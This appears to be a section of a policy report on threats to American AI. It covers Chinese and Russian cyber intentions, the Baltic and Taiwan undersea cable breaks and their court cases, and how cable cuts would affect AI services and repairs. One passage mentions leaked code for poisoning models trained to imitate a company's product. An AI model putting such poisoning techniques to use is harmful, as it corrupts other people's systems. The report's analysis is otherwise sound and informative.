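US intelligence agencies expect China to use its hackers differently in a war, and their assessments link disruptive attacks to an imminent or actual conflict. In 2024, they wrote that Beijing would consider aggressive cyber operations against American infrastructure if it believed a major conflict was imminent, partly to deter the United States from acting (quoted in Joshua Rovner, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once?*, 2024). The 2025 assessment described China as preparing access "for attacks during crisis or conflict", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

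In 2026 Lieutenant General James Adams, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, gave a House subcommittee a slightly broader version, saying the hacking group Volt Typhoon was probably preparing to disrupt or destroy critical services in the event of "increased geopolitical tensions or military conflict". All of these wordings allow for attacks before fighting starts, so "only in war" is a little too strong, and a severe crisis might be enough.

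The agencies don't think such a war is close. Their 2026 assessment, as The Washington Times (2026) quotes it, concludes that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. The United States would probably face "significant but recoverable disruptions to its transportation sector" from Chinese cyberattacks if it intervened against a Chinese attack on Taiwan. When Gabbard (2026) presented the assessment to the Senate in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, she said that foreign governments were breaking into American networks partly to "create options for future disruption".

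Some analysts find the agencies' assessment too mild. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) complain that the agencies hedged on cyber operations already under way and on the most likely form of a Taiwan crisis. It is hard to tell from outside whether the agencies hedged out of caution or doubt.

Beijing regards "information superiority" as an essential condition for fighting a war, according to an analysis carried by The Republic of Agora (2025). China might therefore attack networks before it fires missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* adds that access to American infrastructure could limit Washington's choices in a confrontation, which suggests that China could benefit from that access without launching an attack.

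China might also hold back. *Cyberattack on Civilian Critical Infrastructures in a Taiwan Scenario*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that Beijing would care less about getting caught than about controlling escalation. Attacks on civilian infrastructure could disrupt American communications and military supplies, but they could also widen a war that China wanted to keep local. Beijing might therefore limit its hackers to espionage at first and become more aggressive if its offensive went badly.

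AI plays little part in this. The agencies single out transportation, presumably because it moves troops and equipment. A military planner who wants to slow American forces has little reason to pick a data center that trains chatbots, but more reason to pick one that does military work. Even Feith, who warns that Chinese-made equipment inside American data centers could destabilize the power grid, sets his scenario in a crisis over Taiwan.

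An attack on power, water or communications networks could shut down American data centers even if no one aimed at them. Much of the harm to American AI could also happen in Taiwan, where it gets its chips. Adams says a Chinese exercise in April 2025 showed a growing ability to blockade the island and included targeting its energy infrastructure. A blockade could cut off the supply of new chips even if China attacked nothing in the United States.

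### Russia's record

Russia fits the view less well. In Ukraine it has attacked infrastructure much as the view predicts, but for reasons unrelated to AI. Adams says that in late 2025 Russia stepped up its long-range strikes on Ukrainian energy facilities to inflict hardship on the public before winter. According to The Republic of Agora, Russian strategists, like Chinese ones, treat hacking and information warfare as inseparable. Adams says the war has also made Russia better at combining cyber operations with conventional ones. In a war with NATO, Russia would have good reason to attack power and communications again.

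But Russia's destruction has extended beyond the country it is fighting. According to Adams, investigators since at least early 2024 have linked saboteurs working for Russian intelligence to plots involving arson, sabotage and assassination in Europe. The countries targeted support Ukraine but are not at war with Russia, and Adams thinks Russia aims to weaken that support while staying below the threshold of open conflict.

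Russia, then, seems willing to use deniable violence against countries that help its enemy. The United States has also helped Ukraine, but the plots Adams describes were in Europe. Attacking an American data center would be much riskier than setting fire to a European warehouse, and he reports no such attack.

A war could also start because one side misread the other's preparations. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) warns that because espionage and pre-positioning look alike, a government that finds foreign hackers in its networks during a crisis might fear an attack and strike first. Peacetime espionage could then help start the war in which destruction becomes likely.

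### If the lead could no longer be copied

China can distill only models that it can query. When Lohn testified in April 2026, Anthropic was withholding Mythos, a model whose hacking ability had alarmed security experts. Lohn pointed out that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June. But a laboratory might one day use its best system only for its own AI research, as in the "intelligence recursion" that worries Hendrycks and Khoja, so rivals could not distill it.

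Theft might not be enough either, because a country that stole the weights would still need chips to run them, and China has far fewer than the United States. If progress came from running huge numbers of copies of a model as researchers, a Chinese laboratory with the same model could run only a fraction as many. Laboratories may also get better at spoiling what rivals copy. Lohn says that leaked Anthropic code included a routine for poisoning models built to imitate the company's product.

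At that point the case for restraint looks much weaker. China would be losing and have little left to gain from American laboratories, and slowing them down might be the only thing that still helped. Mahmood similarly expects China to turn to more desperate measures as the race intensifies, perhaps by putting its AI industry under state control. He thinks its intelligence agencies could then both steal from American developers and sabotage them more effectively.

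Lohn would answer that China has a different goal. He argues that American companies are trying to build the most capable system at any cost, while Chinese companies are trying to reach the most users with free models that are good enough for many purposes. Even some large American companies use these models, because they can run them on their own servers. A country that wants the most users can accept being half a year behind, and Lohn warns Americans against assuming that China is as fixated on the frontier as they are.

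Sabotage also hasn't become easier or safer just because copying has become harder. China would face the same risk of reprisal for the same temporary delay, and it could still recruit researchers, smuggle chips, rent them in other countries or put pressure on American suppliers. Mythos itself is a stronger reason for more espionage than for sabotage, because China can't buy or query the model and so has more to gain by stealing it.

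This reply seems right about China's behavior so far, but it depends on Chinese leaders continuing to believe that they can tolerate being behind. If they came to fear that an American lead would be permanent and dangerous, even a short delay could matter a great deal to them, and this view would then predict much the same thing as MAIM. The record of the past few years doesn't rule that out, because Chinese companies have been able to copy American models within months for that whole period.

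## Were the undersea cable breaks deliberate?

The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, estimates that undersea cables suffer 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide. Fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of them. So when a cable fails near a ship with Chinese or Russian connections, an accident is the most likely explanation unless there is evidence of something else.

Since 2023, however, many Western and Taiwanese officials have suspected that sabotage caused a series of cable breaks in the Baltic Sea and around Taiwan. If they are right, China or Russia has been damaging communications infrastructure in peacetime, and the view that they would destroy infrastructure only in a war or on the brink of one is wrong, at least for cables. The breaks would still be little evidence for MAIM, because none of these cables had any particular connection to an AI project.

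### Matsu and the first Baltic cases

In February 2023 the two main cables to Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands close to the Chinese coast, failed within a week of each other. *Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan* (Tong, 2026) describes residents who struggled to book medical appointments and others who bought Chinese SIM cards to get a usable connection near the shore. Taiwanese authorities linked both failures to Chinese vessels, but Tong notes that no public evidence established that Beijing had ordered deliberate interference, and no one was prosecuted.

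The first Baltic case came that October, when the Newnew Polar Bear, a Chinese-owned container ship, dragged its anchor across the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia and damaged nearby telecommunications cables. Finnish investigators recovered the anchor close to the pipeline. *Conventional jurisdictional approaches to protecting submarine cables and pipelines* cites the pipeline as an example of the damage a single ship can do by dragging its anchor. China later told Finland and Estonia that the ship had caused the damage by accident in a storm. In May 2025, Hong Kong authorities charged the captain with criminal damage.

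In November 2024 two more Baltic cables failed within about a day, one between Sweden and Lithuania and the other between Finland and Germany. The Chinese bulk carrier Yi Peng 3 had crossed each of them at about the time it broke. The ship then anchored between Denmark and Sweden for a month while governments negotiated over access, and China eventually let European officials aboard to observe its own investigators. In April 2025 Sweden's accident investigation authority reported that it could not tell whether the crew had dragged the anchor on purpose or failed to secure it properly.

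### Eagle S and the law of the sea

The Cook Islands-flagged oil tanker Eagle S damaged five undersea cables on Christmas Day 2024. It was sailing from the Russian port of Ust-Luga to the Mediterranean when one of its anchors fell to the seabed. *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025) gives the prosecutors' timeline. At 12:26 p.m. the anchor hit EstLink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. At 3:20 p.m. Finnish authorities called the ship to ask about its anchors, and two officers replied that both were up and secure. The tanker sailed on and damaged four telecommunications cables between 6:04 and 6:44 p.m. A few minutes later the crew hauled in the chain on Finnish orders. The anchor had dragged for about 90 kilometers.

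The prosecutors said the anchor fell because the equipment holding it was in terrible condition, and did not claim that anyone had lowered it. They said the winch brake had worn out, the device that should have stopped the chain was loose, a corroded pin had snapped, and somebody had attached a rusty backup cable to the wrong part of the ship. They argued that the three officers on trial must have known the anchor was likely to fall, and that they then ignored an obvious loss of speed. The officers answered that the chief engineer had blamed the engine for the loss of speed, that the weather was bad, and that nobody could see the anchor from the bridge. They said they had told the authorities the anchor was up because nobody had lowered it since they left port.

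The court never decided who was right. The cables lay in Finland's exclusive economic zone, a belt of sea beyond a country's territorial waters where it controls fishing and drilling but foreign ships keep most of their high-seas freedoms. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) explains the rule that mattered, Article 97 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. After a collision or other "incident of navigation", only the ship's flag state or the accused crew member's home country may prosecute.

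The Helsinki District Court dismissed the case on October 3, 2025. According to its public notice, *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025), the court found that the anchor fell because its securing mechanism failed, and that the officers' alleged negligence concerned their duties on board. It therefore treated the case as an incident of navigation, which meant that only the Cook Islands, Georgia or India could try the officers.

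The court had some precedent for this. The convention does not define the phrase, but a 1956 commentary on an earlier treaty counted damage to submarine cables among possible incidents, according to a summary of the ruling in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime case law. But applying the rule to cables protects ships registered in countries that have little interest in prosecuting anyone. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, called the result "completely unreasonable".

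The Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the dismissal on August 27, 2026. It held that the offense had taken place in Finland because the damage and its effects were felt there. The convention gives a flag state exclusive jurisdiction over its ships on the high seas, but according to a second summary in the CML CMI Database, this does not settle whose criminal law applies when an act on board does harm in another country.

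The judges accepted that the anchor might have dropped by accident, and that Finland could not have prosecuted anyone for the drop itself. But they said it was no longer an accident once the crew had given a false answer and sailed on. This reasoning seems to fit the four telecommunications cables better than EstLink 2, which had broken almost three hours before the call. EstLink 2 was by far the most expensive loss. It was out of service for about six months, and its owners want about €105 million from the officers for repairs and lost income.

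The case went back to the District Court, but a trial may never happen. By late October, the Supreme Court had received a request for leave to appeal, according to Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026). The three officers have left Finland, and The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court* describes their return as unlikely.

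Boarding a suspect ship is a separate legal problem from trying its crew. Finland avoided the boarding problem with the Eagle S by getting the tanker to enter Finnish territorial waters before boarding it. One legal researcher argued in an interview with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that countries could make a sound case for boarding ships suspected of damaging cables that land on their territory, even without the flag state's permission. Few governments have tested that argument.

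### Two captains in Taiwan

Taiwan had more success in court with the Hong Tai 58, a Togo-flagged cargo ship with a Chinese captain and crew. In February 2025, the ship broke a cable between Taiwan's main island and the Penghu islands. A Taiwanese court found that the captain deliberately had the anchor lowered where his charts showed cables, and Tong reports that he was sentenced to three years in prison. He denied damaging the cable on purpose.

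Beijing accused Taiwan of exaggerating the incident for political ends. In December 2025, Chinese police said Taiwanese smugglers had been running the ship. Chinese police have an obvious interest in blaming Taiwanese criminals, but it isn't implausible that the ship was smuggling, which would have given the captain reasons to loiter offshore unrelated to the cables.

In April 2026 an expert witness told the US Senate that Europe could learn from the prosecution. In Taiwan's next case, prosecutors investigated the captain of another ship, the Hai Hong Gong 66, but decided in 2026 not to charge him because they did not have enough evidence.

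### Fitburg

The Fitburg case has produced the strongest court finding of deliberate harm in the Baltic so far. The Fitburg, a Turkish-owned cargo ship flagged in St. Vincent and the Grenadines, left St. Petersburg on December 30, 2025 with steel for Israel. The next morning, two telecommunications cables between Finland and Estonia failed. The Maritime Executive's *Captain and Boatswain Go on Trial in Finland for Anchor Dragging Incident* reports that the ship's crew denied any problem when the Finnish Border Guard called. A helicopter crew then saw that an anchor appeared to be down.

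The trial opened in September 2026. The Russian captain, Andrei Maksimenko, and the Azerbaijani boatswain, Vusal Majidov, said they had believed the anchor was secure. They described bad weather and an icy deck that made the anchor controls hard to reach. Maksimenko said he had ordered extra securing wires before leaving port, and Majidov said he had no authority to lower the anchor on his own.

In their closing arguments, prosecutors ruled out an accidental anchor drop (Perälä, 2026, *Olivatko Suomenlahden kaapelivauriot vahinko, tahallinen teko vai seurausta piilevästä teknisestä viasta?*). They said an anchor falling out of control would have made a lot of noise and damaged the ship, and nobody had noticed either. They had found no mechanical fault, although the defense pointed out that ice and mud covered the equipment.

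On November 5 the District Court convicted both men. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) gives the fullest account of the findings. The ship had dragged the remains of an anchor about 130 kilometers, over nine cables and a gas pipeline, and damaged two of the cables. The anchor had been up when the ship left St. Petersburg, and its lock worked. Someone lowered it before the ship left Russian waters, and the drag mark on the seabed runs back to the edge of those waters. The ship sailed on for about two hours after the Finns first made contact. The judges concluded that the act was meant to do society as much damage as possible, and that only chance had limited the harm.

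Maksimenko received three and a half years and Majidov two years and ten months. They must also pay about €1.9 million in compensation, according to CircleID's *Finnish Court Jails Two Ship Crew Members for Baltic Sea Cable Damage*. The judgment is not final, and Maksimenko intends to appeal. Both men deny wrongdoing and dispute Finland's right to try them, according to The Straits Times' *Finland court convicts Fitburg captain and crew member over Baltic sea cable* (2026).

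The same court that had refused to judge the Eagle S officers claimed jurisdiction this time because it considered the offenses intentional, so if a higher court decided on appeal that the crew had only been careless, Finland might lose its right to try them. In Demokraatti's *Professori Fitburg-laivan käräjöinnistä* (2026), Kimmo Nuotio, a professor of criminal law at the University of Helsinki, called the legal question very difficult and said such cases had rarely reached national courts.

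English-language headlines about "aggravated sabotage" can mislead, because a conviction for this Finnish offense does not require a foreign government's involvement. The offense covers causing serious danger to important services by damaging property. Prosecutors had charged the same offense in the Eagle S case, where the court's English translation calls it "aggravated criminal mischief".

### The case for accidents

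The physical evidence from the Eagle S fits an accident well. Prosecutors had good reason to look for sabotage, and they had data from the ship's voyage recorder, transcripts of its radio calls and WhatsApp messages. They still described a badly maintained ship that lost its anchor, and brought a case about neglect. The Star's *Finnish court dismisses case against crew in Baltic Sea cable breach trial* (2025) likewise reported that the charges rested on gross negligence, not on firm evidence that anyone had dropped the anchor to cause damage.

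The false answer to the coast guard can also be explained without a secret order, although it looks worse. The crew may not have checked the anchor and said what it assumed was true, or it may have realized its mistake and lied to avoid an inspection. The owners of the Eagle S had reason to fear an inspection. After Finland seized the ship, Finnish inspectors found faults so serious that they kept it in port until it was repaired.

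Other ships have damaged cables accidentally. In the Eagle S trial, the tanker's manager submitted a February 2025 Reuters report that Sweden had found another Baltic cable break was accidental. The Gulf of Finland is also shallow and crossed by many cables, so a lost anchor there has a good chance of hitting one.

Martin reports that officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas say their governments are increasingly confident that the incidents were accidents and that the Kremlin did not direct them. Their view matters because these governments have little reason to make excuses for Russia and may have seen intelligence they can't publish. But the officials spoke anonymously, and they spoke before the Fitburg verdict, so it is hard to know whether they would now say the same about that ship.

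Those who think the cable breaks were accidents can also cite the Nord Stream explosions as a reason not to assume that Russia is responsible for anything that breaks in the Baltic. The explosions destroyed three of the four Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, and many people in the West immediately suspected Russia. German prosecutors have since indicted a Ukrainian who was a special forces officer at the time, though Ukraine denies any role.

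### The case for sabotage

Supporters of the sabotage view point first to the number of breaks. The maritime analytics firm Windward counts at least 11 cables damaged or cut in the Baltic from October 2023 to the end of 2025, according to MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026). Two ships that had left Russian ports dragged their anchors across the Gulf of Finland, one on Christmas Day and the other on New Year's Eve a year later.

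The eleven broken cables came from fewer than eleven incidents, though. The Eagle S and the Fitburg account for seven of them, and a ship dragging its anchor can easily break several in one afternoon if the crew doesn't notice or doesn't stop. About five cables a year is also not many compared with the 150 or more faults worldwide. A comparison with anchor damage in the Baltic before 2022 would be more useful, but it would have to account for broken cables being much less likely to make the news then.

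The long drags are stronger evidence. Dragging an anchor of more than ten tonnes slows a ship, and an experienced officer should investigate the loss of speed. It is hard to believe that nobody on the Fitburg noticed anything for 130 kilometers, and the court did not believe it. The inference is weaker for the Eagle S, because the crew had a mechanical explanation for the lost speed. A long drag shows at most that someone decided to carry on, and they may have decided this well after the anchor dropped by accident.

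Ship ownership is the most ambiguous part of the case because it fits both sabotage and accident. Many of the ships suspected in the Baltic belong to Russia's "shadow fleet", up to 1,000 aging vessels with obscure owners that carry sanctioned Russian goods, mainly oil. These ships would give a government good cover for deniable sabotage. But old ships whose owners avoid scrutiny are also the most likely to have rusty anchor gear and untrained crews. The case with the best evidence of intent involved the Fitburg, a Turkish company's ship carrying steel.

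Windward has also recorded more ships sailing slowly over or near cables and pipelines, a behavior that some security experts regard as mapping for sabotage. In 2025 the number rose by 52 percent in the North Sea, to 13,079 vessels, and by 88 percent in the South China Sea region, to 18,401. In the Baltic, where the suspicious breaks occurred, it fell by 5 percent, to 526. Ships slow down for many reasons, so these totals don't show how many were mapping cables or pipelines.

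The Russian-linked arson and sabotage plots in Europe that Adams described make it plausible that Russia would pay a sailor to damage a cable by leaving an anchor down, since that would be the same sort of operation. There is still no public evidence that it did.

### Why a captain's conviction does not show a state's order

In the Fitburg case, the court convicted Maksimenko and Majidov for letting the ship carry on when they must have known its anchor was dragging. Prosecutors did not allege that Maksimenko had ordered the anchor lowered or that Majidov had helped to lower it, and they charged nobody else with doing so. The court therefore did not need to determine who had wanted the cables broken.

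A captain might keep dragging an anchor because stopping would cost money, because he was hiding a mistake or some other crime, because a stranger had paid him, or because an intelligence officer had told him to. In each case he could be guilty of the same offense and get the same sentence. To show that a state was responsible, investigators would also need evidence connecting the ship to an official, such as messages, payments or a witness. No court has published such evidence in any of these cases.

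If the Fitburg judges' finding about purpose survives an appeal, it will be natural to suspect that someone besides the crew was involved, because an ordinary cargo crew has no obvious reason to want to do Finnish society as much damage as possible. The location of the drop is weaker evidence than it sounds, since every ship leaving St. Petersburg has to pass through Russian waters.

A competent intelligence service would try to leave no evidence for a court to find, so the lack of evidence of a government order doesn't clear Russia or China. It does count somewhat against state involvement, because Finland has seized two ships and questioned their crews, and prosecutors didn't name a state in either case. Public evidence links the damage to particular ships, and courts have found deliberate conduct on the Hong Tai 58 and the Fitburg. Orders from the Russian or Chinese government are only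 suspected, and for the Eagle S, an accident followed by reckless conduct seems more likely.

### Tools for cutting cables

There is stronger evidence that Russia and China could cut cables deliberately than that they have done so. Two Western officials told Reuters (republished by MarineLink) that Russia's Main Directorate of Deep-Sea Research (GUGI), which operates the country's deep-sea submersibles, practiced using a secret weapon near the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard in spring 2026. They said the weapon was designed to disable cables without leaving evidence of who had done it, but would not explain the technology.

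The officials said British, Norwegian and American forces tracked the Russian vessels and kept them from finishing the exercise. The vessels left without damaging any cables. Britain and Norway took their findings to Moscow as a warning. Russia's defense ministry did not respond to Reuters, and the Kremlin consistently denies carrying out sabotage in NATO countries.

In April, Britain and Norway publicly accused GUGI of attempting covert activity in and near their waters, but the account's claims about a new weapon and the exact location come from two anonymous sources. Both work for governments that want more support for protecting the seabed, so they may have had reason to make the threat sound new.

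If the account is right, it supports the view that Russia is preparing for war more than the view that it is already cutting cables, because the officials said the exercise simulated using the weapon in a conflict with NATO. The account also has little to do with the Baltic cases. The two cables between Svalbard and mainland Norway lie as deep as 2,700 meters, far beyond the reach of an ordinary ship's anchor. Russia could not blame a break at that depth on a careless captain, so to deny responsibility it would need a weapon that left no trace.

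China has made public some of its work on cutting undersea cables. In March 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported that engineers at the China Ship Scientific Research Center, a state institute, had described a device that could cut armored cables at depths of up to 4,000 meters. They presented it as a civilian tool for seabed work. Five years earlier, researchers at Lishui University in eastern China had applied for a patent on another cable cutter.

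These publications show that Chinese engineers have worked on ways to cut undersea cables, and a device that works at 4,000 meters could reach many of the cables that cross deep ocean. They don't show that the Chinese navy has adopted either design or that anyone has used one against a foreign cable. Cutters also have ordinary uses, since repair crews often have to cut a damaged cable before they can lift it to the surface.

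## What cable cuts would do to American AI

American AI needs undersea cables mainly to reach customers, suppliers and data centers abroad. The chips, their power supply and most American users are on the same continent, connected over land. A cable attack would therefore harm some uses of AI much more than others.

### Which uses would stop, slow down or carry on

A training run inside the United States would continue. The chips in a training cluster exchange results constantly, so developers keep them in one building or at several sites joined by fiber over land. They also copy most of the training data to the site before the run begins. The part most exposed to a cable failure is the work of people abroad, whom developers pay to write examples and grade a model's answers. Those files are small, and getting them a few days late would rarely delay a run that lasts months.

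Inference for users on the American mainland would continue over land connections, but users on American islands depend on undersea cables. Mainland service might speed up for a while, because chips that had been serving foreign users would have spare capacity. It could also slow down if a company had been sending some American users' requests to data centers abroad at busy times.

The effect on users abroad would depend on where their model runs. American companies have data centers in Europe and Asia, and a model already copied there can answer local users unless the service has to check accounts or fetch data from the United States. Questions that go to American data centers would need another route. If too much rerouted traffic shared the remaining cables, users would notice congestion as connections started to fail. They would hardly notice the extra distance, since a detour of 10,000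 kilometers adds only about a twentieth of a second each way.

Cable cuts would most disrupt the copying of data between continents. A chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes of text, while a large model's weights can take up two terabytes, several hundred million times as much. Companies also move training data, backups and customers' files between their data centers. Much of this copying can wait until the network is less busy, and in an emergency an employee could carry the weights across the ocean on a plane. The biggest companies can also choose which of their own traffic to send first. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own or lease about half of all undersea bandwidth, according to CSIS's *Safeguarding Subsea Cables*.

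If Taiwan lost all its undersea cables, American companies' work with its chipmakers could stop for a time. American chip designers send their designs to Taiwan as files, then exchange corrections and test results with the factories. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, addressed the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, in March 2026. He said that cutting the 24 undersea cables Taiwan depends on would interrupt chip manufacturing, according to Focus Taiwan. *The Cables Beneath the Strait of Hormuz Are a National Security Test*, also by Hsu, estimates the loss at $55 million a day, but that figure excludes the chips, the loss that would matter to American AI companies.

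Losing Taiwan's cables would not hurt American AI companies right away. Data centers would keep running on the chips they already had, and engineers could send the most urgent files by satellite. All 24 cables are unlikely to fail together except in a blockade or an invasion, which might stop chips from leaving Taiwan even if the cables still worked.

### Rerouting and spare capacity

When a cable fails, network equipment at both ends detects the loss and reroutes traffic, often within seconds or minutes. This works as long as the other paths have room. *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) says that the system copes well with routine faults, but that several at once can use up the spare capacity. Witnesses at a House hearing in November 2025 said that data needs routes different enough for one to back up another, according to The Washington Times (2025).

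In 2022 a volcanic eruption set off an underwater landslide that broke Tonga's only international cable. With no second route, the country was isolated for five weeks. Full restoration, including the cable between its islands, took almost 18 months.

Five of Vietnam's international cables were damaged within a short time in early 2023, and Nikolich and Gallo report that full restoration took nine months. Vietnam stayed online because it could fall back on land connections to its neighbors, but its international service was slow and unreliable.

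The United States is in a position much closer to Vietnam's than to Tonga's, and better than either. Dozens of cables land on its coasts, and they cross two oceans. Americans also get most of their online services from data centers at home, while people in Tonga and Vietnam relied heavily on data centers abroad. When a cable between America and a smaller country breaks, the smaller country will usually suffer more.

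### Repair ships and the queue

Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, who commands the Office of Naval Intelligence, told the commission that about 65 ships worldwide work on fiber-optic communications cables, and that about 20 of them are assigned mainly to repairs (*Rear Admiral Mike Brookes Question for the Record Response*, 2026). Once a ship arrives, it generally needs one to three days to repair a cable in water shallower than 1,500 meters, and a week or more in deeper water. The 2024 average of over 50 days suggests that most of the delay comes before the ship arrives, while cable owners wait for ships, permits and good weather.

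Repairs can take even longer to start. An East Asian cable failed on August 26, 2026, and its repair was scheduled to begin eleven weeks later, on November 10, and last until December 20, according to the Taiwanese journalist 陳 (2026) in *美報告：組盟國海纜維修隊 納台灣船*.

Some cable owners in a region pay jointly to keep ships on standby, while others make their own arrangements or hire a ship after something breaks. Brookes says that if several cables in one region fail at once, the order of repair depends largely on how much traffic each failure affects, what backup remains and which permits are ready.

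To see how a repair queue forms, suppose 20 cables of equal capacity cross an ocean and carry enough traffic to fill 12 of them. Nine break on the same day, and each repair ship needs ten days per cable, including sailing time.

| Days after the breaks | Cables working, with three ships | Cables working, with two ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 14 | 13 |
| 20 | 17 | 15 |
| 30 | 20 | 17 |
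| 40 | 20 | 19 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |

At first, one-twelfth of the traffic doesn't fit on the working cables. After ten days all of it fits again, even with two repair ships, although the last cable isn't back until day 30 or day 50. A single wave of breaks therefore does most of its harm early, and the long repair queue afterwards matters mainly because it leaves less spare capacity if something else goes wrong.

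Now suppose that another cable also breaks every four days. Three ships can just keep up, because they finish a repair every three and a third days on average. They have 12 cables working by day 20, enough to carry all the traffic. Two ships finish a repair only every five days. By day 20 they have ten cables working, a sixth of the traffic cannot be carried, and the repair backlog is still growing. Nikolich and Gallo describe this danger when they write that an adversary needs only to damage cables faster than the repair system can restore them. But a government that cut cables this often for weeks could hardly keep claiming that ships had damaged them by accident.

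Most repair ships are also old, with more than 20 or 30 years in service, according to *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience*. Repairs are less profitable than laying new cables, and demand from AI is part of the reason companies are laying so many. The AI industry's growth is therefore making it harder to get its own cables repaired. Brookes cites an industry study that found that the world will need 20 new cable ships by 2040, at a cost of about $3 billion. Most would replace retiring ships, so the fleet would grow by only five. Shipyards have orders for at least six new ships.

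### Chinese-controlled repairs in the Pacific

S.B. Submarine Systems, a Shanghai company, is one of the three operators behind a major cable repair agreement in the Pacific. Nikolich and Gallo trace its majority ownership to China Telecommunications Corporation, a Chinese state-owned company. S.B. Submarine Systems has repaired cables owned by Google and Meta.

American officials worry that a Chinese crew could spy on a cable while repairing it. Beijing could also tell the company's ships to stay in port, which would hurt its opponents without breaking anything. In the example above, that would be like having two ships instead of three. Refusing to repair a cable would be a form of economic pressure that China could present as a commercial or safety decision.

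Cable owners could hire repair ships from other regions, but those would take weeks to arrive and would leave their own regions short. A Chinese refusal would probably matter most in a crisis that had not yet become a war. Once fighting began, few repair crews of any nationality would want to spend days stationary over a broken cable within missile range, and insurers might not cover them.

The United States has no government-operated cable repair ship. The Navy deactivated its cable ship, the Zeus, in 2025 after about four decades. The government relies on the Cable Security Fleet, a program that pays private owners to keep ships available for government use. Nikolich and Gallo want Congress to expand the program and to give one federal authority the power to decide which cables are repaired first in an emergency.

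The commission went further in its annual report of November 2026, proposing a fleet of repair ships under contract to the US government, with vessels from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan if there were not enough American ones. It also wants the government to offer war-risk insurance to foreign cable ships and to bar hostile countries' ships from working on American cables. Congress would have to pass laws to do any of this. If it passed the ban before the new fleet was ready, American cable owners would lose the use of Chinese ships in peacetime, and repairs would probably take longer.

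### What satellites could carry

Satellites could keep a few important users connected, but they couldn't replace the cables. In *China’s Weaponization of Dual-Use Research Vessels for Undersea Data Dominance*, Macias, Chang and colleagues (2026) reject satellites as a substitute because they have so much less bandwidth. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Submarine cables in Australia, Indo-Pacific face growing attack risk* that undersea cables provide about 99 percent of Australia's international connectivity and satellites provide most of the rest. Even with ten times as much satellite capacity, Australia could replace only about a tenth of what the cables carry.

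Text needs so little bandwidth that a military headquarters or a hospital could still use an American chatbot over a satellite link. Large files are much harder to send. At 100 megabits a second, a good speed for a home satellite connection, two terabytes of a model's weights would take about 44 hours, even with nobody else using the link. A company would do better to put a copy of the model in the region before a crisis.

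Satellites also depend partly on cables. A ground station has to pass on the data it receives from a satellite, and a station on an island may do that by undersea cable.

Other wireless links have similar limits. When the Matsu Islands lost both their cables in 2023, their 14,000 residents relied on microwave radio for six weeks, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The radio link kept them in touch with Taiwan, but a large economy's AI traffic would need far more capacity.

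### The trans-Pacific study and the war game

The most relevant recent scenarios come from *China's Gray Zone Threats to Trans-Pacific Undersea Cables*, a study that the China Strategic Risks Institute wrote for the commission, which published it on September 22, 2026. The researchers built an index of how exposed each cable is to covert sabotage. Its factors include water depth, shipping traffic and ownership, according to CircleID's *Google and Meta Undersea Cables Rank Among Pacific’s Most Vulnerable to Sabotage*.

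They also simulated the loss of cables between the United States and some of its Asian partners. 陳 reports that they found cutting just one cable could leave a direct route without enough capacity and force traffic onto a longer one. This is more worrying than the invented example, in which the cables across the ocean as a whole had plenty of spare capacity, but the two results are compatible because a busy direct route can fill up while other routes still have space.

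The result suggests that cable cuts would make American AI services slower and less reliable for users in some countries. Rerouted traffic still arrives, and a delay of a fraction of a second makes little difference to most AI services. The danger would grow if the alternative routes also became congested. The index is less useful for estimating these effects, because a cable can be very exposed to sabotage and still be easy to do without.

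In July 2026, the US Naval War College held Digital Straits, a multinational war game about undersea infrastructure. Nina Kollars, who also co-wrote the Modern War Institute article on data centers as targets, discussed its lessons in the college's *Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute Holds Multilateral Undersea Infrastructure Wargame*. She said the findings supported the case for countries to work together, get a clearer picture of what is happening and develop realistic ways to defend infrastructure during a conflict.

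These lessons apply well to cable repair. A cable usually has owners and landing points in several countries, and its repair ship may fly the flag of another, so no single navy can protect the whole system. But a war game is better at exposing gaps in planning than at predicting how much traffic would get through, and Kollars's lessons don't include an estimate of the harm to AI. The institute that ran the game plans to study data centers themselves as targets in 2027.

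### Would a cable attack cripple American AI?

*Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* makes the strong claim that the AI race depends on the resilience of undersea cables, because cables connect the world's data centers and the biggest investors in new cables are also among the biggest AI companies. Analysys Mason (2026), a consulting firm, similarly calls cables critical to American technology leadership in a report that argues for faster permits. The cable industry, which would benefit from faster permits, commissioned that report.

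At the House hearing, Tim Stronge, chief researcher at the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography, called the cables "irreplaceable". That is true of the network as a whole, because nothing else can carry so much data between continents. But the United States might still be able to train and run its models without it.

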